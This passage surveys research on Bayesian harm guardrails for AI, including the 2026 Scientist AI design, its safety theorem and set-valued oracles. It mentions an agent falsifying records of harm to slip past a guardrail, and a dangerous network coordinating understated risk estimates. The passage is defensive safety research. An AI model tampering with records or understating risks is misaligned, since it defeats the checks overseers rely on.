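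Bounding the probability of harm also requires a definition of harm. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) describes two kinds. Under the causal account, a decision harms a person if it causes the harm, while under the counterfactual account, it harms her if she would have been better off without it. The two can give different answers when a drug kills a patient who was about to die anyway. Bengio and colleagues require only that harm be a yes-or-no event. They propose defining it in ordinary language and letting the posterior cover several interpretations, so that the most cautious plausible interpretation determines the maximum. They leave open how to collect data informative about harm.

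A system learns about harm from records. As long as those records are accurate, the theories "this action causes harm" and "this action leads to a record of harm" make identical predictions, so evidence cannot distinguish them. A guardrail that used only the most probable theory might use the one about records and allow the agent to falsify the records. With a small enough α, both theories stay plausible. If the true one treats tampering as harmful, the guardrail can block even the first attempt.

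### Follow-up work in 2026

Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) develop the research programme into a design called Scientist AI in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*. They propose training a neural network to approximate the posterior probability of statements in ordinary language, without ever rewarding it for the effects of its answers. A guardrail then uses the same network to estimate how much releasing an answer would raise the odds of harm, compared with giving no answer.

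This guardrail uses the average risk over theories, not the maximum. It can still react to a minority theory because it measures the relative increase in the odds of harm. Suppose staying off the pond carries a risk of 0.001 under every theory. Crossing raises the average risk to 0.0077, so the odds of harm rise almost eightfold. The guardrail would stop the robot if its limit were a fivefold increase, but not if it were tenfold.

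The main theorem of the 2026 paper bounds the probability that training produces a dangerous network, meaning one whose approved answers together raise the odds of harm by more than a set amount. The bound is the product of two numbers. The first is the largest share of dangerous networks, before training, among those with a similar training error. The second is the factor by which training can increase that share. Bengio and colleagues argue that both are small, because a dangerous network would have to understate risks in a coordinated way across many questions, and nothing in the training rewards this. They acknowledge that neither number can be computed directly in practice.

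The theorem also measures harm by the posterior, whereas the 2024 bound applied to the true theory. It therefore gives no protection if the posterior assigns too little probability to a hazard because of a poor prior or too little data, and the paper explicitly excludes such errors. The theorem further assumes that the guardrail would keep the total risk acceptable if the network matched the posterior exactly. Many answers that each pass the check could still add up to a large risk, as the 25 pulls did in the bandit game.

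Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, considers predictions that change what they predict. If investors read an oracle's forecast for a start-up, announcing a 10% chance of success may make 10% correct, while announcing 90% may make 90% correct. An oracle that picks one of these numbers influences the company's future. Heitzig proposes that the oracle instead report a set of probabilities, chosen by a fixed rule so that the resulting probability stays within the set however a reader narrows it down. For simple questions, and under a mild assumption, the set is an interval from the probability if the oracle says nothing to the value a reader would reach by asking repeatedly until the answer stopped changing.

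*AI Safety* (2026) treats the Scientist AI guardrail as one layer of protection and recommends adding different, partly independent controls.
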